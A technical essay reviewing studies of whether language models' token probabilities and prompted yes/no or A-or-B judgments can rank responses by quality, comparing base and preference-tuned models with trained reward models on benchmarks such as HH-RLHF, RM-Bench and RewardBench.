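The log-ratios can show almost certainly which prompt produced a response without being as reliable about which response is better. When one response came from each prompt, a difference of more than 30 between their log-ratios means odds of over 10¹³ to 1 about which prompt produced which response. GPT-4 rated the good-prompt response better in only 80% of such cases, and in 35% of cases where the difference was between 0 and 10, though it could also declare ties. The scores were still good enough for training, since GPT-4 preferred the 7-billion-parameter model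 trained on them in 40% of comparisons with one trained by reinforcement learning on the dataset's human labels, and preferred the latter in 38%.

The prompts partly replace preference labels, because they specify the quality to select for in a few words instead of a few hundred comparisons. Bayes' rule would also hold for a model that had not learned what "ethical" means, but its two probabilities would be nearly equal and its rankings would be close to guesses. The mathematics therefore determines what each score compares and which terms cancel, but how often the comparison agrees with raters has to be measured for each kind of text, with length controlled.

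## Measurements of likelihood rankings in released models

If next-token training gives a model a usable reward, a base model's probabilities should rank responses much better than chance. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) published the first broad measurement in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* and found that the models did no better than guessing on most datasets. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported that a score built from a model's probabilities matched a leading trained reward model. Much of the disagreement comes from the response pairs they used. Some of it may come from preference labels, because the model that Li and colleagues tested had already had a lot of preference training.

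### Fourteen models on six datasets

Chen and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples from each of six preference datasets and computed the probabilities that 14 open models gave to the responses. They ranked the responses once by summed log-probability and once by the mean per token. Seven of the models were base models: GPT-2, two sizes of Pythia, and 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral, OLMo and Gemma. Their ranking accuracies on the four datasets made up of pairs were:

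| Dataset | Source of the labels | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness, test set | Crowdworkers | 49.9–52.9% | 45.5–46.5% |
| Alpaca comparisons, ties removed | Several raters per pair | 49.8–53.6% | 40.2–42.1% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test set | Reddit votes | 40.6–44.9% | 23.5–24.8% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, training set | Reddit votes | 56.3–58.1% | 35.1–35.6% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise | Synthetic pairs written by models | 81.5–93.6% | 65.9–78.2% |

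On 1,000 pairs, random guessing would score between 47 and 53% about 95% of the time. All of the HH-RLHF results for the mean are in that range, and so are most of the Alpaca ones. On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 ranked four responses to each prompt, a model had to reproduce the whole order. Using the mean, the base models did this for 2.1 to 2.7% of prompts, while random guessing would do it for 1 in 24, or 4.2%, if the labels contain no ties.

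The sum scores below chance on all the human data, and its bias towards short responses is the obvious reason. If raters pick the longer response 60% of the time, always picking the shorter one scores 40%, which is about what the base models scored on the Alpaca comparisons. GPT-2, from 2019, got 40.2% and Gemma 7B got 40.4%. Gemma 7B encodes far more knowledge than GPT-2, so a score that is nearly the same for both probably doesn't measure knowledge.

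On the Reddit data, every base model scored about 57% on the training sample and about 43% on the test sample with the mean. Memorised training labels can't explain the gap, because GPT-2 shows it too and is three years older than the dataset. The two samples must contain different sorts of text. A likelihood ranking's score can apparently differ by 14 points between two samples of the same dataset, so a single score close to 50% doesn't tell us much.

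On the synthetic pairs, by contrast, accuracy does improve with more capable models, from 81.5% for GPT-2 to 93.6% for Llama 2 7B. Chen and colleagues don't explain the exception. My best guess is that the two writers differed greatly in quality, so likelihood only had to separate competent text from text that is incoherent or off topic.

### Preference training hardly changes these rankings

The tuned models did not do much better. On the Alpaca comparisons, Chen and colleagues report that four preference-tuned models scored 53 to 54% with the mean and 40 to 42% with the sum, although their fuller results give one of the four, Gemma 7B IT, 55.6% with the mean. Llama 2 7B scored 53.0% as a base model and 53.4% as a chat model. Tülu 2 scored 53.2% before DPO and 53.4% after it.

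A base model's poor score is therefore weak evidence that it has no concept of a good response. The same measurement also doesn't detect the effect of the millions of preference labels used in training Llama 2's chat model.

This happens because DPO's loss depends on how far training has moved the log-probabilities of the two responses relative to the reference model, not on which response is now more probable. Suppose the reference model gives the better response a log-probability of −50 and the worse one −40, and after some training the values are −48 and −45. With β at 0.1, the implicit reward is now 0.7 higher for the better response, which gives it a 67% chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry formula. The worse response is still more probable, so likelihood ranking counts the pair as wrong.

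Chen and colleagues calculate how low the loss has to go before the order reverses. If the reference model favours the worse response by c in log-probability, the tuned model ranks the pair correctly only when

$$\text{loss} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

In the example c is 10, so the loss must fall from 0.69 at the start of training to 0.31 to reverse the ranking, but it has only reached 0.40. Larger gaps quickly become impractical to reverse. In one HH-RLHF pair, the preferred response is a long paragraph on how to evaluate VPN services, and the other is "You're welcome." Pythia 2.8B assigns the short reply a log-likelihood 457.6 higher. If β is 0.1, reversing that order requires a loss of about 10⁻²⁰, but the loss after training was 3.05.

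To see how often reversals happen, the researchers trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF with DPO and tracked 1,000 training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings when the validation loss was lowest. Most of the drop in loss came from wider margins on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

Perfect training would do much better. At DPO's optimum, the ratio of the two responses' probabilities is the reference model's ratio multiplied by

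$$\left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where a is the share of raters who prefer the better response. If 75% prefer it and β is 0.1, the factor is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which overturns any gap smaller than 11. With β at 1 the factor is only 3. Across the range of β that Chen and colleagues tried, the median ideal accuracy for the Llama 2, Tülu 2 and Zephyr models was 97 to 99%. Real training stops far short of this optimum, because the model starts to overfit first.

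Reversing more rankings would not necessarily make a better chatbot. Early in DPO training, Pythia's likelihood ranking improved along with its win rate as judged by GPT-4. Later the ranking kept improving while the win rate fell.

Later work suggests that the paper's title is too strong, because a model can learn preference rankings that its raw probabilities don't show. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are much easier to check than to find. On new networks, the log-ratio of the trained model's probabilities to the starting model's was higher for the real cycle than for a false one 99.3% of the time, yet the model never wrote a correct cycle. They also prove that, in general, the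 log-ratio can rank every pair correctly even if the probability of a correct response has risen by no more than a constant factor.

### A score that matches a trained reward model

Li and colleagues tested their reward on RM-Bench, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. RM-Bench compares every style of correct response with every style of wrong one. In the easy comparisons the correct response has the showier style, in the normal ones the styles match, and in the hard ones the wrong response is showier. The results, with three ways of prompting the same Qwen model for a judgment, were:

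| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from probabilities | 86.9% | 74.4% | 49.4% | 70.2% |
| Skywork, a trained reward model | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Prompt: is this response good? | 70.7% | 65.3% | 57.8% | 64.6% |
| Prompt: is response 2 better? | 70.3% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 61.4% |
| Prompt: score from 1 to 10 | 57.7% | 43.8% | 57.7% (as printed) | 44.2% |

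The last hard score looks like a misprint, since an average of 44.2% implies about 31%. Scores from 1 to 10 produce many ties, which would explain this weak baseline's score of only 15.5% on code if ties count as errors.

The narrow win over Skywork depends on how the averages are calculated, so calling it a draw seems fair. Skywork's average gives equal weight to chat, maths, code and safety, while Li and colleagues' own average appears to weight them roughly by number of prompts. With equal weights, the score from probabilities leads 71.5% to 70.1%, but with weights by number of prompts, it trails 70.3% to 72.1%.

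Matching a good reward model is still impressive, especially on the normal comparisons, where style can't help. But the score did well in only two of the four areas, with 84.7% on chat and 91.2% on safety, against 56.7% on maths and 53.2% on code. The way Liu, Yao and colleagues built the benchmark may account for some of this. For chat, they had GPT-4o put factual errors into its own correct responses, and a language model should assign low probability to a false word in otherwise fluent text. For maths and code, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and kept one correct and one incorrect attempt, so both are the kind of text GPT-4o tends to write.

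Li and colleagues weight early tokens more heavily, which may also reduce accuracy on long solutions because a mistake near the end barely affects the score. However, Skywork scores the whole response and did only slightly better, with 60.6% on maths and 54.5% on code.

The drop from 86.9% on easy comparisons to 49.4% on hard ones shows that this score depends heavily on style. The direction of the effect is surprising, because a plain sum of log-probabilities should do better when the wrong response is longer. The weighting removes most of the length penalty, but that doesn't create a preference for detailed, formatted text. Qwen's chatbot training might have created one by making that style more probable. When asked whether a response is good, the same model was much less sensitive to style, with a gap of 13 points between easy and hard comparisons instead of 37.5.

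Li and colleagues also showed that instructions can change the ranking. They used pairs from four domains, with labels based on what suits each domain, and put a description of one domain in the prompt. On the academic pairs, accuracy was 76.9% with the academic prompt and 30.4% with the entertainment prompt. On the entertainment pairs, it was 52.6% with the academic prompt and 72.1% with the entertainment prompt. The model can evidently apply several standards, depending on a sentence or two in the prompt.

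### The labels behind Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct

Li and colleagues describe extracting their reward from a pretrained or supervised fine-tuned model, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had also been trained on pairs of good and bad responses. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the base model was first fine-tuned on more than a million example responses, then trained with DPO on about 150,000 pairs, mostly in areas such as maths, code and instruction following. The developers sorted responses into good and bad with automatic checks, and used both human and automated review to make the pairs more reliable.

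Reinforcement learning came last and used a reward model trained on preference pairs labelled by people and automated systems. The labelling criteria were truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and lack of bias. The chat and safety parts of RM-Bench mostly test truthfulness and harmlessness, and they are the two parts where the score from probabilities did well.

The 70.2% came from a chatbot already trained on preference labels. It shows that such a model's probabilities can rank responses about as well as a separate reward model, which is useful to a developer, but it doesn't show how well the base model could rank them.

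It's hard to tell how much the preference training contributed. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that it could be little, since DPO changed Tülu 2's score by only 0.2 points on the Alpaca comparisons. But tuning can also change likelihood rankings a lot. On the synthetic pairs, Gemma 7B scored 93.1% with the mean, while its tuned version scored only 56.6%. I expect preference training to contribute most on safety, because the correct response to a harmful request in RM-Bench is a refusal, and harmlessness training makes refusals more probable. The Qwen guidelines would lead to the same prediction.

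Running the test on the Qwen2.5 base model would remove most, but not all, of this problem. The developers filtered its pretraining data with Qwen2-Instruct models and its synthetic training text with a reward model. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes training the Qwen2-Instruct models on preference pairs with DPO. Preference labels therefore influenced which text the Qwen2.5 base model was trained on. An older base model, such as Pythia or Llama 2, would provide a cleaner test.

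### Why the two papers disagree

Both papers rank responses by how probable a model finds them, but they differ in almost everything else:

| | Chen and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Mostly human votes on responses that differ in many ways | Mostly two GPT-4o responses, one with a verified error |
| Length | Plain sum or mean, with lengths often very different | Early tokens count most, and a third of comparisons match in style |
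| Prompt | The response continues the prompt | The user's message contains both the query and the response, under headings |
| Models | Seven base models and seven tuned ones | One preference-tuned model |

The choice of pairs could account for the whole disagreement. Llama 2 7B scored 52.1% on HH-RLHF and 93.6% on the synthetic pairs with the same method. That difference of 41.5 points is about twice the gap between the two papers' main results.

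*RewardBench* (Lambert et al., 2024) scored trained reward models on a group of older test sets that includes HH-RLHF, the Reddit data and the summary comparisons. Leading reward models with a separate output for the score got between 71 and 75%. Some had trained on data from the same sources, but the larger Starling model, which had not, still got 71.4%. Likelihood rankings of similar data are mostly at or below chance. On RM-Bench's normal comparisons, however, the trained model and the score from probabilities both get about 74%.

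Preference labels thus seem to help a lot with predicting which of two quite different responses people will choose, but little with spotting an error in one of two similar responses. This is what we'd expect if models learn what is true from pretraining, and learn from labels how people weigh accuracy, detail, tone and length. The result for errors is less certain because the Qwen model had preference training.

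### Ratios instead of raw probabilities

Lambert and colleagues scored ten DPO models with and without the reference model to test whether probability ratios rank responses more accurately than raw probabilities. Accuracy was clearly lower without the reference model. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that DPO's effect shows in how probabilities change from the reference model, and hardly at all in the final probabilities.

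DPO models did badly on the older human data even when scored with the reference model. Tülu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters scored 47.7%, 49.5% and 52.8%. The same models scored 95.8 to 97.5% on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs and 71.8 to 74.1% on its reasoning pairs, where the code often differs by only a token or two. These models had been trained on preference labels, so such training doesn't guarantee high accuracy on human votes when responses are ranked by a likelihood ratio.

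None of these ratios is label-free, and we can't tell from the results how well a label-free ratio between an instruction-tuned model and its base would work.

Liu, Bai and colleagues scored responses using two contrasting prompts, one "harmless" and one "harmful". The scores' accuracy was close to chance on responses from other sources, but models trained on such scores did well against other methods. With GPT-4 as the judge, their wins exceeded their losses by an average of 35.6 percentage points on PKU-SafeRLHF, 33.9 on HH-RLHF's harmlessness prompts and 27 on its helpfulness prompts. Their responses were also rated less harmful by a separate public model that scores harmfulness.

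This is likely because the method trains on responses the model wrote itself, which are the ones it ranks well. The smaller gain on helpfulness suggests that a harmless response is easier to describe in a prompt than a helpful one.

### Hidden states and surface tokens

Razin and colleagues asked why implicit rewards generalise worse than ordinary reward models. Both can start from the same language model and use the same labels and loss. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the hidden state, the list of numbers the network produces after reading the whole response. An implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of the response's individual tokens.

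In their analysis, they hold the hidden states fixed and work out how one training step on a labelled pair changes the score of some other response. For an ordinary reward model, the change is proportional to

$$\langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}} \rangle$$

where each h is the hidden state for a prompt and response. The new response gains if its hidden state is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. Its exact words matter only through the hidden state, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings.

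The change in an implicit reward is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. Each term contains a similar product of hidden states, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the tokens. The coefficient is positive when the tokens are the same, but it can be negative when they differ. For example, the chosen response might be "Yes" and the new response "Sure", with the model giving "Yes" a probability of 0.5, "Sure" 0.4 and "No" 0.1 in both contexts. The coefficient is then 0.42 between "Yes" and "Yes", but −0.48 between "Sure" and "Yes". Raising the reward for "Yes" therefore lowers it for "Sure", although they mean the same thing, because a higher probability for one word leaves less for the other in the same position.

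In an experiment with small models, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, then trained ordinary and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary reward models were right every time and the implicit ones about 2% of the time. This is far below chance, so the implicit reward models had learned the opposite preference for the new wordings.

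With real preference data, the difference is smaller and doesn't always favour the ordinary reward model. The researchers trained six instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, with these average accuracies:

| Test data | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
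| Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Razin and colleagues do not explain why the implicit reward did better on maths and code. The result agrees with Liu, Yao and colleagues' finding that DPO models did better on RM-Bench than comparable ordinary reward models. The implicit reward's reliance on surface tokens may hurt it less when correctness depends on a single symbol. After training on maths alone, though, neither kind of reward model did much better than guessing on chat and code.

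All of these models learned from preference labels, so the experiments don't measure what a base model had learned beforehand, but they do suggest where to look for it. In the agreement experiment, Razin and colleagues also fitted a linear separator to the hidden states from before training. The separator ranked about 97% of the paraphrased pairs correctly for the base models and all of them for the instruction-tuned models. The base models' hidden states therefore already distinguished agreement from disagreement across different wordings, even though an implicit reward trained on the same examples ranked the paraphrased pairs in the wrong order.

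Agreement is a much simpler property than quality, so this result doesn't directly apply to quality. But Razin and colleagues note that reward models can be competitive even when only the final linear layer is trained. In such a model, the labels can only set weights on features that the network already computes, although some of those features may come from earlier tuning. Information about quality is therefore more likely to show up in a base model's hidden states than in the probability it assigns to a whole response, which also depends on length, wording and style.

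## Tests that ask the model which response is better

The researcher gives the model a request, one or both responses and a question about them, then looks up the probability of a single-token answer, such as "Yes". This method avoids much of the effect that length and wording have on a response's probability.

A judgment of this kind works much like a reward model. In most language models, a token's logit is the product of the final hidden state h and a vector u that belongs to the token, so

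$$\log\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})} = \langle h,\; u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}\rangle$$

A reward model's score is ⟨h, w⟩. Training on preference labels produces w and usually adjusts the rest of the network too. A prompted judgment instead uses a direction already fixed by next-token training, and relies on the wording of the question to line up information about quality with that direction. A base model that judges well this way didn't need labels to find the direction, while one that judges badly may still have the information in h, along a different direction.

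### Four ways to ask

For the two responses about Schrödinger's cat, the prompts might be:

| Format | Sample prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | Here are two answers, (A) and (B). Which is more accurate? The answer is: | Probability of "A" relative to "B" |
| Yes or no | Here is a question and an answer. Is the answer correct and helpful? Reply Yes or No. | Probability of "Yes" relative to "No", one response at a time |
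| Number | Rate this answer from 1 to 10. | The number |
| Reasoning first | Compare the two answers step by step, then name the better one. | The verdict after the reasoning |

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used the first format. They compared the log-probabilities of the two options and rescaled the probabilities to sum to one. If a base model gives "A" a probability of 0.03, "B" 0.01, and the rest to text that doesn't answer the question, the rescaled values are 75% and 25%. Rescaling therefore gives a preference even if the model would rarely answer in the right form. The AlpacaEval 2.0 prompt, reproduced in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), labels the responses "m" and "M" instead. Pairwise questions risk producing cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which can't happen when each response is given its own score.

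Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, ranked responses by the model's probability of answering "Yes". In one example, the task is to write a function that returns the n-th Fibonacci number. A correct solution got a "Yes" probability of 0.67, and one with an extra line that wrongly returns 2 for n = 2 got 0.35. A general tendency to say yes doesn't change the ranking, because it adds the same amount to both log-odds.

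When a model rates responses with numbers, ties are common. When Garg and colleagues tried a scale that goes up to 5, an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B ranked only 1.6% of code pairs correctly, with ties apparently counted as errors. If nearly all the other pairs were ties, half a point for each would have raised the result to about 50%. Malik and colleagues do give partial credit for ties on RewardBench 2, where prompted judges also tend to repeat the same rating. Another remedy is to average the possible ratings, weighting each by its probability. If 8 is the most likely rating for two responses, but one is more likely to get a 9 than a 7 and the other a 7 than a 9, their averages might be 8.2 and 7.8.

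Bai and colleagues added "Let's think step-by-step" before the verdict. *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (2025) also has the judge write a short explanation first. Reasoning lets the model check a calculation or find a bug, but it makes the verdict's probabilities too extreme. The reasoning usually names the winner, so the probability of either verdict is then close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues found that the probabilities were reasonably well calibrated without reasoning, but with it they had to limit them to between 40 and 60% before training on them.

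### Swapping the order

Judges given both responses tend to favour the one listed first. Researchers can separate this position bias from a real preference by asking again with the order reversed. If d is the log-odds the judge would give the correct response if order had no effect, and b is the amount added for being listed first, the correct response gets d + b when it comes first and d − b when it comes second. Half the sum of the two results is d, and half their difference is b.

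For example, a judge might give the correct response an 80% chance when that response comes first and 40% when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41, so d is 0.49 and b is 0.90. This judge picks the first response both times, so its picks alone don't show which response it prefers. Averaging the log-odds gives the correct response a 62% chance. Shuffling the order at random makes a test fair on average, but it doesn't recover this preference, because the pair still counts as wrong half the time.

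An A-or-B test can therefore miss a distinction that the model makes, which is why Garg and colleagues didn't run one on their open models.

### The first comparisons, in 2021

Work by Askell and colleagues is often a starting point for the claim that large language models can already recognise good behaviour. In December 2021 they tested models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on about 200 pairs of responses. They had written the pairs themselves, roughly fifty each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other qualities. Accuracy rose with model size, and rose further when they began the input with a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant.

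The models weren't asked for a judgment, however. For a query q and a response a, the score was

$$\log\frac{P(a\mid q)}{P(a)}$$

This score ranks responses by likelihood, corrected for how probable each response is on its own. By Bayes' rule it equals log P(q|a)/P(q), so it measures how much more probable the query is given the response. Like the ratio between two prompts, it removes much of the advantage of short stock replies. Askell and colleagues report that the choice of metric significantly affected their results.

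The test is otherwise unusually well controlled. The models had no preference training, and their training text predates the spread of chatbots. Two of the researchers wrote the prompt before any of the comparisons existed, and did not tune it. The prompt contains no example of an assistant refusing a harmful request, yet it improved the larger models' accuracy on harmlessness too. This is some evidence for selection, since describing one kind of assistant seems to have elicited related qualities as well.

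The same small team wrote the prompt and the test pairs, so both probably reflect the same idea of what a good assistant is. The team also did not try to separate good values from general ability, so a larger model may have done better simply because it understood the conversations. The models scored highest on honesty, which the researchers found a bit ironic because the same models made things up when people talked to them.

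### A prompted model against a trained one

A year later, models could choose correctly on well over 90% of these pairs, so Bai and colleagues added 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms, for a total of 438. This time they asked pretrained language models to judge which response was better by answering A-or-B questions, and compared them with reward models trained on several hundred thousand human preference labels.

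The trained reward models still outperformed the language models at 52 billion parameters, the largest size tested. Reasoning before choosing a response significantly improved the larger language models' performance, and averaging over five samples of reasoning improved it slightly more. Bai and colleagues expected from the trend that language models larger than 52 billion parameters would be competitive with the trained reward models.

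The small remaining gap is striking, but the comparison has two weaknesses. In some of the new pairs, evasive answers such as "I can't answer that" are rated worse, but the reward models had probably learned to favour such answers from the crowdworkers' labels, so they were tested on a different standard from the one they were trained on. The gain from reasoning may also depend on preference labels. When Bai and colleagues later used reasoning to produce training data, they generated the reasoning with a model already trained on human judgments of helpfulness, because it reasoned better than the pretrained one.

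They then had the pretrained model label 182,831 pairs of responses for harmlessness, each according to one of 16 written principles, such as choosing what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. Crowdworkers judged a chatbot trained on these labels less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. The new chatbot had an advantage because the crowdworkers had been told to prefer answers that weren't evasive. Its training still relied on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and the pretrained model's prompts included several solved examples, each of which is in effect a preference label.

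Even so, 16 sentences and a few examples had replaced tens of thousands of labels. They probably could not have done so unless the pretrained model already had a concept of harm. Changing the principles could also change how the model weighed different qualities. When the chatbot became preachy, the researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage accusatory responses, and its behaviour seemed to improve.

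### Base models and their tuned versions

Garg and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of base models with their own tuned versions. They tested six pairs on RewardBench, using the probability of "Yes". Weighting every subset within an area equally, as they do, gives these accuracies, with the base model before the arrow and the tuned version after it:

| Model | Chat | Code | Maths | Safety | Average |
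|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 54.7 → 64.4% | 50.5 → 52.8% | 23.5 → 88.1% | 59.5 → 80.5% | 47.0 → 71.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.3 → 62.1% | 61.6 → 67.2% | 98.2 → 98.2% | 52.2 → 80.2% | 66.3 → 76.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.5 → 59.6% | 54.4 → 73.9% | 77.2 → 55.0% | 62.5 → 87.9% | 61.9 → 69.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.0 → 61.3% | 68.7 → 70.9% | 98.0 → 96.2% | 54.6 → 83.9% | 67.6 → 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.2 → 60.9% | 81.3 → 80.6% | 24.6 → 46.3% | 59.3 → 86.1% | 53.8 → 68.5% |
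| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.8 → 78.3% | 85.8 → 83.1% | 68.5 → 56.2% | 85.1 → 93.2% | 75.0 → 77.7% |

A trained reward model, Skywork 8B, averages 88.2% when scored the same way. The tuned Llama and Qwen models all had preference training. Mistral's developers described theirs as fine-tuned on public instruction datasets, so it probably had no preference training, although some of those datasets contain text written by preference-tuned chatbots.

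The tuned version has the higher average in every pair, but the gain varies widely by area. For code, the base models average 67% and the tuned ones 71%. Both Qwen base models score slightly higher on code than their tuned versions, so they could apparently recognise a bug before preference training. For chat, where a judge has to weigh several qualities, the base models average 54% and the tuned ones 64%. The likelihood rankings showed a similar split between correctness and preference.

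The other two columns are harder to interpret. A score of 23.5% on maths can't be due to guessing, so the two sets of solutions must differ in something besides correctness, perhaps style, that some models favour and others don't.

The safety prompts partly reveal the answer, because they describe the response as a refusal and ask whether it is appropriate. In four of the five safety subsets, the better response is a refusal, so a model can score well by picking the response that fits the description. When Garg and colleagues gave the tuned Qwen 7B prompts drawn at random from all areas, its accuracy on safety fell from 93.2% to 57.9%, while its accuracy on code fell only from 83.1% to 81.0%. The 23-point average gain on safety may therefore come largely from tuned models being more sensitive to the prompt.

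The researchers also used preference labels to choose the prompts. They generated candidate prompts for each area, tested them on 50 labelled pairs from RewardBench and kept the most accurate. This draws little information from the labels, since picking one prompt out of 16, for example, takes only four bits. But they made the selection with the tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, the model with by far the largest gap between base and tuned versions. The prompts may simply suit it better than the others.

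Accuracy is much lower on RM-Bench, where the errors are subtler. The base models scored between 40 and 58% on chat, 49 and 55% on code, and 45 and 53% on maths. The tuned models were only a little better, apart from Qwen 7B, which scored 68.7% on chat. Skywork scored 60.7%, 51.6% and 64.7% respectively. A base model of this size can evidently recognise many bugs when asked, but it mostly misses small factual or mathematical errors in this format.

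Garg and colleagues also trained models using the models' own judgments. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.2 1B on demonstrations, had it rate its own responses, and then trained it with DPO using those ratings. Its average over five benchmarks rose from 7.8 to 13.2%, compared with 14.9% when Skywork supplied the ratings. For the tuned Mistral 7B, the average rose from 53.5 to 54.4%, too small a change to mean much in a single run. The Llama result suggests that even a weak judge can supply useful training data, possibly because some of that model's responses were bad enough to be easy to reject.

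### Scores of prompted chat models

Larger chat models do much better. On the original RewardBench, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists 86.7% for GPT-4o, 84.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 84.1% for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, compared with 93.8% for a trained Skywork reward model. Training a small model as a judge also helps. In *S2J* (2025), the tuned Qwen2.5 7B scores 79.1% with prompting alone, while judges trained from 7-billion-parameter models score 80 to 88%.

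On the harder RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues report:

| Judge | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (trained) | 84.1% | 84.6% | 66.3% | 77.6% | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (prompted) | 79.5% | 75.5% | 61.9% | 89.8% | 88.1% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 (prompted) | 76.5% | 82.7% | 41.9% | 74.9% | 89.5% | 86.2% |
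| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (prompted) | 75.4% | 73.3% | 54.4% | 75.0% | 90.3% | 92.1% |

The average also includes the Ties subset. Gemini's lead in maths makes sense, since a model that can solve a problem can check an answer to it. Skywork is probably much smaller than the prompted models but still scores highest overall, so training on preference labels can apparently make up for a large difference in general ability, at least on tests like these. The prompted models date from 2025, and current ones would presumably score higher.

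Even high scores are weak evidence about base models, because all the prompted models in the table have had preference training. Their developers trained them to be helpful, accurate and harmless, which is nearly what the benchmark tests. Other chat models also helped to make the labels. Malik and colleagues kept only the factuality pairs on which GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed, so a high score on those pairs partly measures agreement with other chatbots.

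Asking the same questions of the base models that these chatbots started from would be informative, but Google and Anthropic haven't released those models. Studies of judges rarely use base models as judges, even when they are available. All nine judges in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) are instruction-tuned, although some of the models they judge are base models. The seven judges in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) are also instruction-tuned.

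### Failure to judge or failure to answer

A base model that scores 54% on chat may be better at ranking responses than its score suggests, because it might continue the prompt with a third response or another question instead of giving a verdict. On this view, tuning mostly teaches the model to give a verdict, and the gap between base and tuned models reflects a difference in output format rather than in ranking ability.

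There is good evidence that the format of the test affects scores. As a base model, Llama 3 8B did worse on code than the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, which would be surprising if the scores measured knowledge of code. Mistral's tuned version gained 10 points on average, probably without any preference training of its own. Even a capable chat model's scores depend on how the question is asked. Garg and colleagues report that GPT-4o mini scores 91.7% on safety when they use the probability of "Yes" and 78.4% when it picks one of two responses. On maths, it scores 59.5% with the first method and 73.4% with the second.

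Malik and colleagues filtered the factuality pairs in RewardBench 2 by asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the most accurate response and keeping only the pairs where it picked the benchmark's answer. As a general judge in the same benchmark, the model got 73.3%. Some of the drop from 100% may be randomness, but most of it probably comes from asking a different question, one that didn't lead the model to apply the relevant information it had.

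The objection that a base model fails because of the test's format can excuse any low score. If a low score never counts against the model, no prompted test can show that preference labels created the ability to rank responses. A researcher could test the objection by teaching the model the format without teaching it preferences, either by showing it example comparisons with randomly assigned answers or by fine-tuning it to answer unrelated questions with "Yes" or "No". If accuracy then rises close to that of the model trained on preference labels, format was the problem. If it stays near chance across many such attempts, a lack of knowledge becomes the better explanation.

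*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that adding examples of judging to the prompt improved most models with at least 14 billion parameters, while most smaller ones couldn't use them. All the base models that Garg and colleagues tested are smaller than that, so their low scores on chat are weak evidence that they don't know which response is better, though they aren't evidence that they do. The strong results on code are more informative, since a model that didn't understand the question couldn't consistently pick correct code over buggy code.

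### Length, style and a model's own text

A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025) lists three biases that earlier studies had found in judges: towards longer answers, the first answer and the judge's own outputs. Reversing the order of the answers addresses only the bias towards the first answer.

The size of the style bias depends on the question. In Li and colleagues' RM-Bench tests, the gap between easy and hard pairs was 13 points when they asked whether each response was good, but 19 points when they asked whether the second was better. Some judge prompts, including the one in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, instruct the model to ignore length, order and the assistants' names. This can only help if the model can detect how much length affects its verdict, which is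 doubtful for a base model.

Base models don't necessarily favor long answers the way chatbots do. Garg and colleagues found that base Mistral 7B correctly ranked 20.0% of RewardBench's easiest Alpaca pairs, but 63.1% of a set matched for length. The easy pairs compare a strong model's responses with a weak one's, and the strong model's are probably longer, so Mistral may have ranked long responses lower. The gap was much smaller for base Qwen 7B, which scored 46.7% and 54.4%. A bias for or against long responses can make a model misrank pairs that people find easy.

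The preference for familiar text persists after training on labels. Malik and colleagues collected responses from eight models to 977 prompts and had reward models rank them. Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's responses higher than other reward models did, and the same was true for Qwen and Tulu. The effect was slight but statistically significant, and it remained when they compared only reward models trained on the same preference data. The labels can't explain that remaining difference, so it must come from the starting models.

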